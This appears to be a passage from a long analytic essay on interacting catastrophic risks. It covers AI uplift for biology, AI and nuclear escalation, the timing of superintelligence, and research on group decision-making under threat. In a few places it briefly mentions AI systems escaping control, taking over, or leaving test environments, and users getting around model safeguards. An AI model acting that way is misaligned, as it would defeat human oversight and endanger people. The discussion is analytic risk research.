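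War, hunger, disease and debt have affected one another for as long as there have been states, and after the event a historian can link almost any two of them. A critic can therefore object that the idea of a combined risk only renames ordinary interdependence. A defender can reply that the strength of the links matters even if the links are not new. Suppose that each crisis sets off half of another crisis on average. One initial crisis then leads to a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two crises. If each sets off nine-tenths of another, the total is ten. If each sets off one or more, the total grows without limit. A fairly modest strengthening of familiar links could therefore leave a world unable to absorb shocks that it once could.

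This reply shows what could happen, but nobody has measured that average for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Calling these dangers a polycrisis adds nothing until somebody says which danger affects which, whether it makes the other more or less likely, and by how much.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) attempts part of this for AI. The think tank held workshops with more than 300 people on how AI might affect biology, cyber security, nuclear stability and armed forces. Like Liu and colleagues, it treats risk as a product, here of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three. AI may help attackers do more, add complex systems whose faults nobody notices, and leave less time to respond when something goes wrong. But it can also lower these factors, for instance by helping defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Multiplying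 the factors doesn't show which effect is larger, so each link between AI and another danger needs its own evidence.

### AI and engineered pandemics

AI's effect on pandemic risk is the link with the most evidence. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on text that includes much of what biologists have published. Some people fear that these models could give a person with little training the skills to make a dangerous virus.

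In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

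The difference looks small for a single year but adds up. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be

at 0.3% a year: 1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

at 1.5% a year: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

The experts gave no ten-year forecast, so the constant rate is an assumption. The survey's threshold is also far below extinction. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, 8,000 times as many. An epidemic that large could become more likely for the same reasons, but the survey gives no figure for it.

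Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the higher figure applied to the present. But a forecast that "if A happens, B is more likely" does not have to mean that A causes B. Ord makes a related point about climate change, that cutting emissions lowers the risk itself, while learning that the climate is less sensitive to emissions lowers only our estimate of it. An expert asked to imagine AI reaching that level unexpectedly early might have raised her forecast partly because this suggested that AI in general was advancing fast. Some of the fivefold increase may therefore reflect what experts would infer from the test result, rather than the effects of the tested ability.

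The experts also thought that precautions by governments and companies would remove most of the increase. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes their trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight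 weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

The main test was whether a person could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

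So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this difference could also be due to chance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The help seems to have been modest, and a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

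AI looks much more useful when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. In many cases the models did better alone than with a novice's help. The laboratory trial suggests some reasons why this advantage did not carry over to the laboratory. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A person who has never handled living cells may learn more from watching someone handle them than from reading a correct answer.

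Neither experiment tested the whole route to an epidemic. Participants in the laboratory trial made adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease, in a well-equipped laboratory funded by others. An attacker would have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, keep it viable and spread it. On the other hand, the trial cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills. It also used models from the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

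Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's result. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists' median was 40% and the superforecasters' was closer, at 16%, but the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance.

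After 65 of these people learned the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. The median forecast in that case was only 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%, presumably because skill is just one of the things an attacker needs.

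These forecasters gave their initial estimate of 0.3% after o3 had matched the virologists, whereas the earlier survey's experts had predicted 1.5% if AI did this. The comparison is loose, because the two groups contained different people and the later question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. But it suggests that people become less alarmed by an ability once AI has it and no epidemic has followed. They may have learned something from the absence of an epidemic, or they may simply have got used to the ability.

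### AI and nuclear war

The evidence on AI and nuclear war consists mainly of arguments and historical comparisons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) contains the most complete argument. It considers a race between the United States and China to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. According to the paper, either country could lose the race, the race could start a war, and the winner could lose control of the AI.

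AI could turn a crisis into a war by leaving less time for decisions. If one side's weapons and computers act within seconds, the other side has a reason to automate its own response, and might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate part of a retaliatory launch, and a weak state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want something similar.

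Automation could make the decision better or worse. A machine does not panic, and it might detect a misunderstanding that would mislead a tired general. But it might also miss something that people grasp intuitively. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that AI programmed to treat opponents as rational actors might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also manipulate the system, as people have repeatedly done with the most advanced models. Leaders unaware of these faults could trust its advice too much.

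AI could also make it harder for rivals to judge each other's strength. An intelligence service can count missiles and aircraft in satellite images, but it can't measure an AI model's abilities that way. Two governments could therefore each believe they were stronger and expect to win a war. The misjudgment would be worse if one side had secretly broken into the other's computer systems before a confrontation.

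Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Some analysts fear that AI could find the submarines and mobile launchers needed to retaliate, or run a missile defence that stopped any missiles launched by those that survived. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence directed the efforts. Others expect spies to steal any decisive advance before it gives one side a lasting lead. Rendall and colleagues accept that these sceptics may be right, but point out that fear of a first strike could by itself make a government quicker to launch.

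Their most distinctive argument is that the prospect of superintelligence could provoke a preventive attack. States have sometimes gone to war because they expected a rival to become much stronger and preferred to fight first. A country that believed its rival was about to build superintelligence could reason the same way and sabotage the rival's computers, bomb its data centres or start a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

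Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this would happen. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and leaders may regard it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a country determined to build it. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power because of something that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

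A leader who doesn't believe superintelligence is possible has no reason to bomb a rival's data centres, but also little reason to make sure her own country's AI is safe. Persuading leaders to take the technology seriously could therefore reduce the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of a war over it.

AI might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help inspectors verify arms agreements, reduce misunderstandings between governments and make promises easier to enforce. Rapid economic growth might leave states with less to fight over. They conclude that the net effect is very hard to predict. This seems right because most of their mechanisms depend on technology nobody has built, and the few historical cases involve weapons that were easier to count and understand than AI.

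How much this link matters also depends on what one wants to prevent. If AI doubled the direct existential risk that Ord assigns to nuclear war, total existential risk would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. But doubling the probability of a nuclear war would be terrible on any ordinary view, even if humanity survived. The war could also destroy whatever cooperation had kept AI and biotechnology under control. Ord's larger figure for great-power war is meant to include this effect.

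### War and pandemics

There is very little evidence about how war and engineered pandemics affect each other, because an engineered pandemic has never happened and wars between great powers have been too few to support a statistical estimate. War does help disease spread, since soldiers and refugees carry it and fighting destroys hospitals and water supplies. The influenza pandemic of 1918 spread with the troops of the First World War. But influenza pandemics have also begun in peacetime, so the war may have changed the speed or severity of the outbreak rather than caused it.

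The threat of war could also make biological weapons more likely, because a government that expects to fight for its survival has more reason to develop them and less reason to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues more broadly that worse relations between countries would make it harder to agree on slowing dangerous technologies. This is plausible, but he gives no data. Hostility could also offer some protection. Countries that distrust each other may prepare better defences against biological attack, and if they respond to an outbreak differently, a single mistaken policy is less likely to harm everyone.

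A pandemic could start a war if one country blamed another for releasing the disease, or saw that its neighbour's army was too sick to fight. It could also prevent a war by leaving both armies too sick to fight. There is so little evidence that any estimate of how a pandemic would affect the risk of war is mostly a guess.

### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI could also make every other danger worse by slowly weakening societies. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead describes a sudden event, in which a system becomes powerful enough to escape control and takes over. McAleese calls this a *step risk*, a danger concentrated around a single transition. He contrasts it with a *state risk*, which lasts as long as the world stays in some condition. Asteroids are a state risk because there is a small chance every year that one will hit Earth.

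On the gradual account, AI harms would accumulate instead. Cyberattacks might make banks and hospitals unreliable, automated propaganda might damage trust, and a few companies or governments might gain more power than anyone could check. People could survive any one of these, but together they might leave a society too weak to recover from a war or an epidemic it would once have survived. No single AI system would need hostile goals, or even unusual capabilities.

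Rendall and colleagues describe one way this could happen even if AI systems do what their owners want. States that use AI mainly to gain power would tend to push aside states that don't. Each government might therefore feel forced to hand more decisions to machines, although most would prefer that none did.

The two accounts call for different precautions. If engineers learned to give AI the goals they intended, they would remove most of the danger of a takeover. The gradual harms would remain, because they come largely from people using obedient systems to compete, steal or deceive. Stronger banks, hospitals and courts would help against those harms but do little to stop a superintelligence.

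The main weakness of the gradual account is that societies also repair themselves. Banks fix their software after an attack, voters remove governments and new laws limit companies. Harm accumulates only if it arrives faster than people can repair it, so testing the account requires evidence about both speeds. A long list of harms is evidence only about how fast harm arrives. Sudden takeover is also easier to recognise as existential, whereas a gradual decline could stop while people can still recover.

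Gradual harm also complicates estimates that give each danger its own figure. If AI-driven cyberattacks destroyed trust between two nuclear powers and they went to war ten years later, one forecaster might count the catastrophe under nuclear war and another under AI. Ord's measure handles this better because it counts only the catastrophes that would not have happened without the AI.

### Would safe AI reduce the other dangers?

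Removing AI would also remove any protection it might provide. A safe superintelligence could perhaps design vaccines within days, detect new pathogens or help governments verify that their rivals had disarmed. If so, humanity is more exposed to biological and nuclear threats each year it goes without one.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss an extreme version of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), as an objection to their own view that people should prepare for many challenges now. According to this objection, a hostile superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while a safe one could solve the remaining problems, so the only thing worth working on today is making superintelligence safe. In their example, if AI is about to make drug discovery vastly faster, searching for drugs by hand will help only the patients who fall ill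 before then.

Relying on a safe superintelligence to solve the other dangers works only for those that can wait. A pandemic that arrives before it will kill people even if a cure would have come later, and a nuclear war could ruin the cooperation needed to build the AI safely. It also matters whom a safe system obeys. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and a perfectly obedient superintelligence controlled by a government at war might not make anyone else safer.

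McAleese tried to quantify the benefits and risks of delaying superintelligence. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the continuing risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and similar dangers at 0.003% a year. On these figures, waiting a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

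The comparison becomes closer once it includes new technologies. McAleese added up Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other risks that people might create, and got about 8% for the century. Spread evenly, this is roughly 0.08% a year. Waiting then has two effects, which a simple product brings together:

Chance of coming through safely = chance of surviving the wait × chance that the AI is safe when it arrives

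By McAleese's figures, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50% with no delay and about 51% (99.92% × 51%) after a year's delay, so waiting is better. The delay would make no difference if the other dangers carried a risk of about 2% a year, which would add up to an 86% chance of catastrophe over a century. Few people think engineered pandemics and nuclear war pose anywhere near that much existential risk.

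The result depends much more on how quickly AI becomes safer. Suppose researchers had already reduced the risk from superintelligence to 1%, and another year's work would lower it only to 0.98%. Waiting that year would remove 0.02 percentage points of AI risk but add about 0.08 points of risk from other dangers, so it would be better to go ahead. Delay is therefore likely to lower total risk while safety research is making fast progress against a large risk, and to raise it once most of that progress is over.

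McAleese's two central numbers, the 50% and the yearly percentage point, are guesses, and he admits that both are very uncertain. He also does not assume that people would use a delay well. As computing power became cheaper, a longer wait might let many more organisations build superintelligence, and the least careful of them could succeed first. He prefers to slow the dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, though this would require cooperation between rivals, which an arms race makes difficult.

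Delay looks much worse to someone who counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will eventually die, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting for their sake. But the paper does not address which date would minimise existential risk. Someone who also cared about future generations could accept all of Bostrom's calculations and still want to wait, because those generations would lose little from a fifty-year delay but would never exist if superintelligence killed their ancestors.

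## Do groups reason worse under threat?

A delay in building superintelligence would help only if people used the time well. They might not, if the dangers themselves impair collective judgement, as Berlinski and the Bulletin's board both claim. Fear and pressure are one way this could happen. Psychologists have studied a narrower form of the question since the 1940s, mostly by putting individuals or small groups under stress and recording how they make decisions.

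### The threat-rigidity hypothesis

The best-known theory comes from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to a threat in much the same way:

1. They take in less information. Attention narrows, and they consult fewer sources.
2. Control tightens. Fewer people make the decisions, and those people sit higher in the hierarchy.
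3. With less information and fewer people involved, they fall back on whatever response they have practised most.

Suppose a company's sales collapse. Its managers stop reading market research, the chief executive takes over every large decision, and she cuts costs as she did in the last recession. These responses may save the company if the cause is another recession, but they may ruin it if customers have moved to a new technology.

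Staw and colleagues argued that rigidity can raise an organisation's chance of surviving or its chance of failing. Habit helps a pilot whose engine is on fire, because she has practised a drill and has no time for anything else. It fails when the situation has changed so much that earlier lessons no longer apply. A nuclear winter or an escaped AI system would be new to everyone, so habit would be a poor guide, although parts of the response, such as rationing food, would be familiar.

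Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, explain that a threat in this sense is an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests, so a danger nobody notices cannot make anyone rigid. The Bulletin's board called leaders "complacent and indifferent", but complacent people do not feel threatened, so the theory cannot explain their complacency. It could still explain how the same leaders behave toward a rival country that frightens them.

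The theory's predictions for groups also depend on where members think the threat comes from and whether they expect to overcome it. If they blame something outside the group and expect to win, they should unite, support their leader and ignore unusual proposals. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, they should become less united and start to dissent, and their leader's position should weaken. People who cite the paper often forget this second prediction. The theory is also hard to test after the event, because a historian can explain either unity or division by choosing a suitable account of what the members believed.

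Staw and colleagues based their case on earlier experiments on individuals, many from the 1940s and 1950s, on research on conformity in groups, and on studies of organisations in crisis. They collected no new data. "Threat" and "control" had somewhat different meanings across these studies, and they acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. A student facing an electric shock and a company facing bankruptcy are both under threat, but they may not respond in the same way.

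More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research that uses the theory. It found that the theory had become popular in many fields, but that researchers often neglected its assumptions and had done little to develop it. The review called for work on which threats produce rigidity, the circumstances in which the theory holds or fails, and how the effects develop over time. *Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Gilbert, 1975), a review of over a hundred studies for the American military, had already listed the nature of the threat in a crisis among the important questions that the evidence could not settle.

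Some newer work follows organisations over time. Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* used a quasi-natural experiment, in which an outside event exposes some firms to a threat and spares others. It found that the threat of losing knowledge could make firms' research and development less dynamic, though some firms stayed adaptive. These conditions are closer to a society's than those of an hour-long laboratory experiment, but losing commercial knowledge is a mild threat compared with nuclear war.

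### Stress and individual decisions

There is reasonable evidence that stress narrows individuals' thinking. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that stress impaired working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or rules). Shields (2016) cites evidence that stressed people also act more from habit and less with a goal in mind. These results fit the first and third steps of the hypothesis.

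The effect on people's actual choices looks smaller. In 2016 the psychologists Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 experiments with 1,829 participants. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022) reports Starcke and Brand's main results: stress increased risk-taking by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks lost money or points, and by 0.01, practically nothing, in other tasks.

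An effect of 0.26 is easy to miss in everyday life. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen stressed person would take more risk than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if stress had no effect.

Dreyer and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the result can vary from person to person. They asked half of 80 students to give a speech about their own death in front of two judges, subtract 17 repeatedly from 2,043, and then hold an arm in very cold water. The other students did dull versions of these tasks. Everyone later played a card game in which two of the four decks offered large wins but lost money in the long run. The stressed students whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose most made safer choices than both the stressed students whose cortisol rose little and the unstressed students. But Dreyer and colleagues grouped the stressed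 students by their hormone levels rather than assigning those levels at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled eleven studies of choices such as €20 now or €40 in a month, and found no effect of stress. Several earlier experiments had suggested that stress makes people care less about the future, which would matter a great deal for dangers that could take decades to arrive. A choice about €20 is a poor stand-in for a government's choice about pandemic defences, but the result removes one of the simplest reasons to think that frightened people become short-sighted.

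### Teams under stress

A group can correct one member's mistake or repeat it, so results for individuals do not settle what happens in teams. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the second step of the hypothesis, the tightening of control, on 78 students at a US Navy technical school. For each of 25 pairs of chequerboard patterns, a student chose the one with more white in it, saw his partner's answer, which usually disagreed with his own, and then made a final choice. The partner was an actor on videotape, introduced to some students as a lieutenant, who outranked them, and to others as a seaman, whom they outranked. Half of the students were also told, falsely, that tear gas would enter the room while they worked, and were told that only their own final score would count for the team.

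Under threat, both the junior and the senior partner gave way more often. If threat centralised control, the junior partner should have done so, but the senior partner should have given way less often.

| Student's rank relative to partner | Kept his own answer, no stress | Kept his own answer, under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57% | 41% |
| Higher | 73% | 60% |

Stressed seniors deferred to their partners almost as much as unstressed juniors did. By a rough calculation from Driskell and Salas's statistical test, the effect of stress was about one standard deviation, much larger than any effect in Starcke and Brand's results.

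Driskell and Salas chose patterns with no right answer, so the experiment does not show whether listening more was wise. They also combined the tear gas with extra responsibility for the result, and either could have made the students less sure of themselves.

A team can fail badly when its junior members defer to their leader. Driskell and Salas describe a study in which airline captains pretended to become partly incapacitated during a simulated landing, and a quarter of the flights crashed because the first officer did not take over. This does not prove that stress was the cause, since first officers may defer to captains on calm flights too.

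Another experiment produced results closer to the hypothesis. Twenty-seven teams of three worked on a complex planning problem. Some first heard that the oxygen level might fall while they worked, though it never did. These threatened teams used less information and held fewer discussions, and their leaders became more controlling. Leaders therefore responded differently to threat in the two experiments. This may be because a senior student in the navy experiment only had to accept or reject an answer, while a leader in the planning experiment had to run a discussion, which takes time and patience that a frightened person may lack.

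Stress may also harm a team's performance by shifting members' attention from the team to themselves. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, found that stress caused this shift and that teams whose members kept the wider view performed better. The effect of stress on performance became much weaker once the researchers controlled for the shift. That suggests the shift caused much of the harm, though some other effect of stress could have damaged both team perspective and performance.

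The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Shapiro and Gilbert concluded that people who feel short of time consider fewer options, decide earlier than they need to and make more mistakes. They considered this finding well supported, but their standard was not very demanding. It required two sound studies, and either evidence from real decisions or a finding that seemed "intuitively applicable" to them. Bowman (2002), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*, describes a later experiment by Janice Kelly and Steven Karau that used a *hidden profile*, a problem in which each group member knows different facts and the best option becomes clear only when they combine them. Unexpectedly, groups in a hurry tended to solve it better than groups with ample time.

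Dijkstra, Renden and colleagues (2021), in *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, looked for studies of teams under realistic pressure outside medicine and found only 15 from 2008 to 2020. The teams included aircrews, builders, students and nuclear power plant operators. Under stress, teams tended to focus narrowly on the immediate task, become less clear about who was responsible for what, and understand the situation less well. Dijkstra and colleagues rated four of the studies good, seven fair and four poor, and several covered fewer than 20 teams.

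One of the 15 studies suggests that groups can use less information without deciding worse. Among 14 nuclear control-room crews observed in a simulated crisis, the best had shorter and simpler exchanges that involved fewer people. A crew that knows its job may need to say very little, so an observer who counted only the amount of talk could mistake an expert crew for a rigid one.

People also differ in whether they experience pressure as a threat. Psychologists call it a *challenge state* when people feel able to meet the demands on them, and a *threat state* when they do not. De Wit, Jehn and Scheepers (2012), in *Coping with intragroup conflict*, found a consistent link between the threat state and rigidity when group members disagreed about a decision. In one of their studies, they told the two states apart by measuring the heart and circulation. The same deadline might therefore make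 one team rigid and another more determined. This would help explain why the experiments disagree, and it makes the effect of any real danger on a group harder to predict.

### Groupthink

In 1972, the American psychologist Irving Janis proposed that members of a close-knit group can want to agree so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically, which he called *groupthink*. *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) describes his model, in which a threat from outside makes groupthink more likely, as does a leader who discourages debate. Janis listed eight symptoms, including an illusion that the group cannot fail, pressure on people who disagree, and doubts that members keep to themselves. He expected these to produce faulty decision-making, in which the group considers few options, searches poorly for information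 and makes no plan for failure. This would in turn make a disaster more likely.

Janis drew the model mainly from case studies of American foreign policy, including failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He compared these with some successes, but he knew how each case had ended when he judged the discussions that led to it. Someone who knows that a decision failed will search the records for advisers who kept quiet. Successful groups may have had just as many quiet advisers, but nobody had a reason to look for them.

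Later work supports this worry. Choi and Kim quote a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who re-examined historical cases with a standard rating method. In two American military rescue attempts, for the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980, the policymakers showed many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink. Both operations still went badly. A careful group can be unlucky or fail to carry out a good plan, so a bad outcome is weak evidence that the group reasoned badly.

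Experiments allow a fairer test, because the researcher decides which groups face the conditions Janis described. Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve (1992) noted that earlier experiments had given the theory only weak support. In their own experiments, they used group labels to make some groups more cohesive and threatened the self-esteem of members in some groups. Groups under both conditions made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted. But cohesion and threat each affected some of the groupthink symptoms that members reported separately, rather than in combination. In a further experiment, groups under both conditions made better decisions if they had an excuse ready in case they did poorly. This suggests that members were protecting the group's good opinion of itself, a narrower explanation than a general wish to agree.

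Choi and Kim tested the model by asking 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies to describe a crisis from the past year and rate how their team had handled it. Someone in a good mood might rate everything highly and so create false correlations, so they compared the ratings from one half of each team with those from the other half. The symptoms of groupthink fell into two sets. The first set, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and shared rationalising, correlated with faulty decision-making at 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with the team's performance was a weak −0.19, which could easily be due to chance. The second set, a sense of unanimity, invulnerability and moral rightness, correlated with better performance at 0.47.

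A model that treats all the symptoms as harmful therefore looks wrong, at least for office teams. But team members gave these ratings from memory, and a team that got through its crisis may remember having been confident and united because things turned out well. Answers to the questions about unity were also poorly consistent with one another, and Choi and Kim called their division of the symptoms into two sets tentative. The evidence that silencing dissent goes with poorer deliberation is much stronger than the evidence that poor deliberation leads to bad outcomes.

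Janis may also have been wrong about what starts the process. Staw and colleagues pointed out that every case he used involved an external threat, so threat rather than cohesion may have impaired the groups' reasoning. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* reports a simulated conflict that partly supports them. Groups that came to feel much more threatened solved problems less well, whether or not they became more cohesive. But groups that were cohesive and becoming more so also did worse, regardless of how much the threat they felt had increased. Either condition may therefore be enough to impair problem solving, or some groups may have felt more threatened because they were failing.

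The psychologist Clark McCauley argues that a close group's decisions depend on what attracts its members to it (in *The Science of Decision Making across the Span of Human Activity*, Fay, Astorino-Courtois and colleagues, 2015). One kind of attraction leads to premature agreement, while another pushes the group to a more extreme position than its members would have taken alone.

### Panic and cooperation in disasters

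Sociologists have studied fires, floods, earthquakes and bombings since the 1950s and have found that mass panic is rare, even though real disasters frighten people far more than the threat of tear gas does. People look for their families, pass on information and help strangers. After earthquakes, neighbours often pull out most of the trapped survivors before professional rescuers arrive. On 11 September 2001, most people below the points of impact in the World Trade Center left by the stairs in reasonably good order, and many stopped to help others.

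Officials who expect the public to panic may delay a warning to keep people calm, which leaves less time to escape. In New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor moved police officers from search and rescue to stopping looters, amid reports of violence that were often false or exaggerated. This resembles the second step of the threat-rigidity hypothesis, in which the people in charge tighten control. If the hypothesis applies here, threat may impair officials' judgement more than the public's.

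The public may not resist mistakes that leaders make under threat. Driskell and Salas cite an early observation by Janis that disaster victims tend to obey leaders' instructions almost automatically. This obedience would help if an official knew which road was safe, but if she were wrong, everyone who followed her instructions would take the wrong road.

People can also cooperate without judging well. Neighbours who share food and shelter can just as readily pass on a false rumour. In a pandemic, gathering to comfort one another would spread the disease, so people would have to learn a less natural way of helping. Disaster research is good evidence that frightened people do not turn on one another, but much weaker evidence about whether they would correctly judge an unfamiliar, invisible danger.

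### From an hour to several decades

The laboratory experiments measured people's decisions during a threat or soon after it, but nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. Most people feel no fear of them on most days. They may have got used to the danger, as some forecasters perhaps did with AI's biological skills. If so, a long threat might produce neglect instead of rigidity. Or it might wear people down in ways that a one-hour experiment couldn't detect. Little is known about this, and DeBode and colleagues have asked for research over longer periods.

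Students in a laboratory team share a task and usually a goal, but a country also contains parties, companies, courts and newspapers that have different goals and habits. When one of them narrows its attention, another may gain by pointing out what it has missed. A society's large size can therefore protect it against rigidity, but only while people remain free to object.

Free societies may not remain free under threat. Driskell and Salas cite a 1940 study by the sociologist Joyce Hertzler, which examined dictatorships from Caesar's to Napoleon's and found that practically all of them had followed a period of stress or emergency. This is suggestive, but Hertzler started from dictatorships and looked back for emergencies, so the study has the same weakness as Janis's choice of cases. To learn how often an emergency leads to dictatorship, one would also have to count the emergencies after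 which people kept their freedom.

Staw and colleagues' theory is especially hard to apply to a whole country because it makes different predictions for external and internal threats. Americans who see AI mainly as a contest with China face an external threat, and if they expect to win, the theory predicts that they will unite behind their leaders and repeat what they did in earlier arms races. Americans who blame their own AI companies face an internal threat, and the theory predicts distrust and division. Since both groups live in the same country, almost any behaviour would fit the theory. Berlinski describes fractured societies, which resemble the second pattern. Most of the experiments examine the first pattern, so even strong evidence that threatened teams become rigid would do little to support her account.

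The experiments apply best when a few people must respond quickly to a long-standing danger. An officer who sees a missile warning, a laboratory team that discovers a leak and engineers whose AI system has left its test environment would all face conditions similar to those studied. They would probably consider few options and do what they had practised, and a junior member with an important doubt might not voice it.

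These people can prepare for years, unlike the students in a laboratory. In *Reexamining threat rigidity*, Plotnick and Turoff (2009) argue that crew resource management can make people less rigid in a crisis. Airlines developed this teamwork training partly to get junior officers to speak up. Shapiro and Gilbert found that established groups handled crises better than groups formed on the spot, and recommended doing everything possible to extend the time before a decision.

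## How have national leaders reasoned in crises that could lead to war?

In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers had to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They believed that a mistake could kill many millions of people, a far greater danger than the tear gas or thin air that people feared in the stress experiments. Psychologists could not test these leaders, but their letters, speeches and recorded discussions survive, as do the words of leaders in many other crises. Researchers have scored such texts for *integrative complexity*, a measure of how far a speaker recognises several legitimate points of view and connects them.

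### How scorers rate a text

*Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) describes a scale from 1 to 7 with two components. *Differentiation* means recognising more than one side of a problem, or more than one reasonable view of it. *Integration* means seeing how these are related, for example as a trade-off. A passage with neither scores 1, one with only differentiation scores 3, and one that also has some integration scores 5. A score of 7 requires a general principle that explains how the parts affect one another. Scorers give even numbers to passages that only hint at the next level.

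To take two invented examples, a minister scoring 1 might say, "They understand nothing but force, so we must strike now." A minister scoring 5 might say, "A blockade gives them time to back down without humiliation, but also time to finish the missiles, so we can afford to wait only if the building stops." The score depends on the structure of the argument rather than its conclusion, so a complex argument for bombing would score higher than a simple one for peace.

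Scorers usually rate one paragraph at a time and average the scores of at least five randomly chosen paragraphs for each leader and period. *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010) reports that researchers remove names and dates as far as they can and shuffle the paragraphs before anyone scores them. A second scorer then checks 10% to 20% of the paragraphs. Scorers are therefore less exposed to hindsight than Irving Janis was when he looked for groupthink in decisions whose results he already knew, although they might still recognise a famous crisis from a single paragraph.

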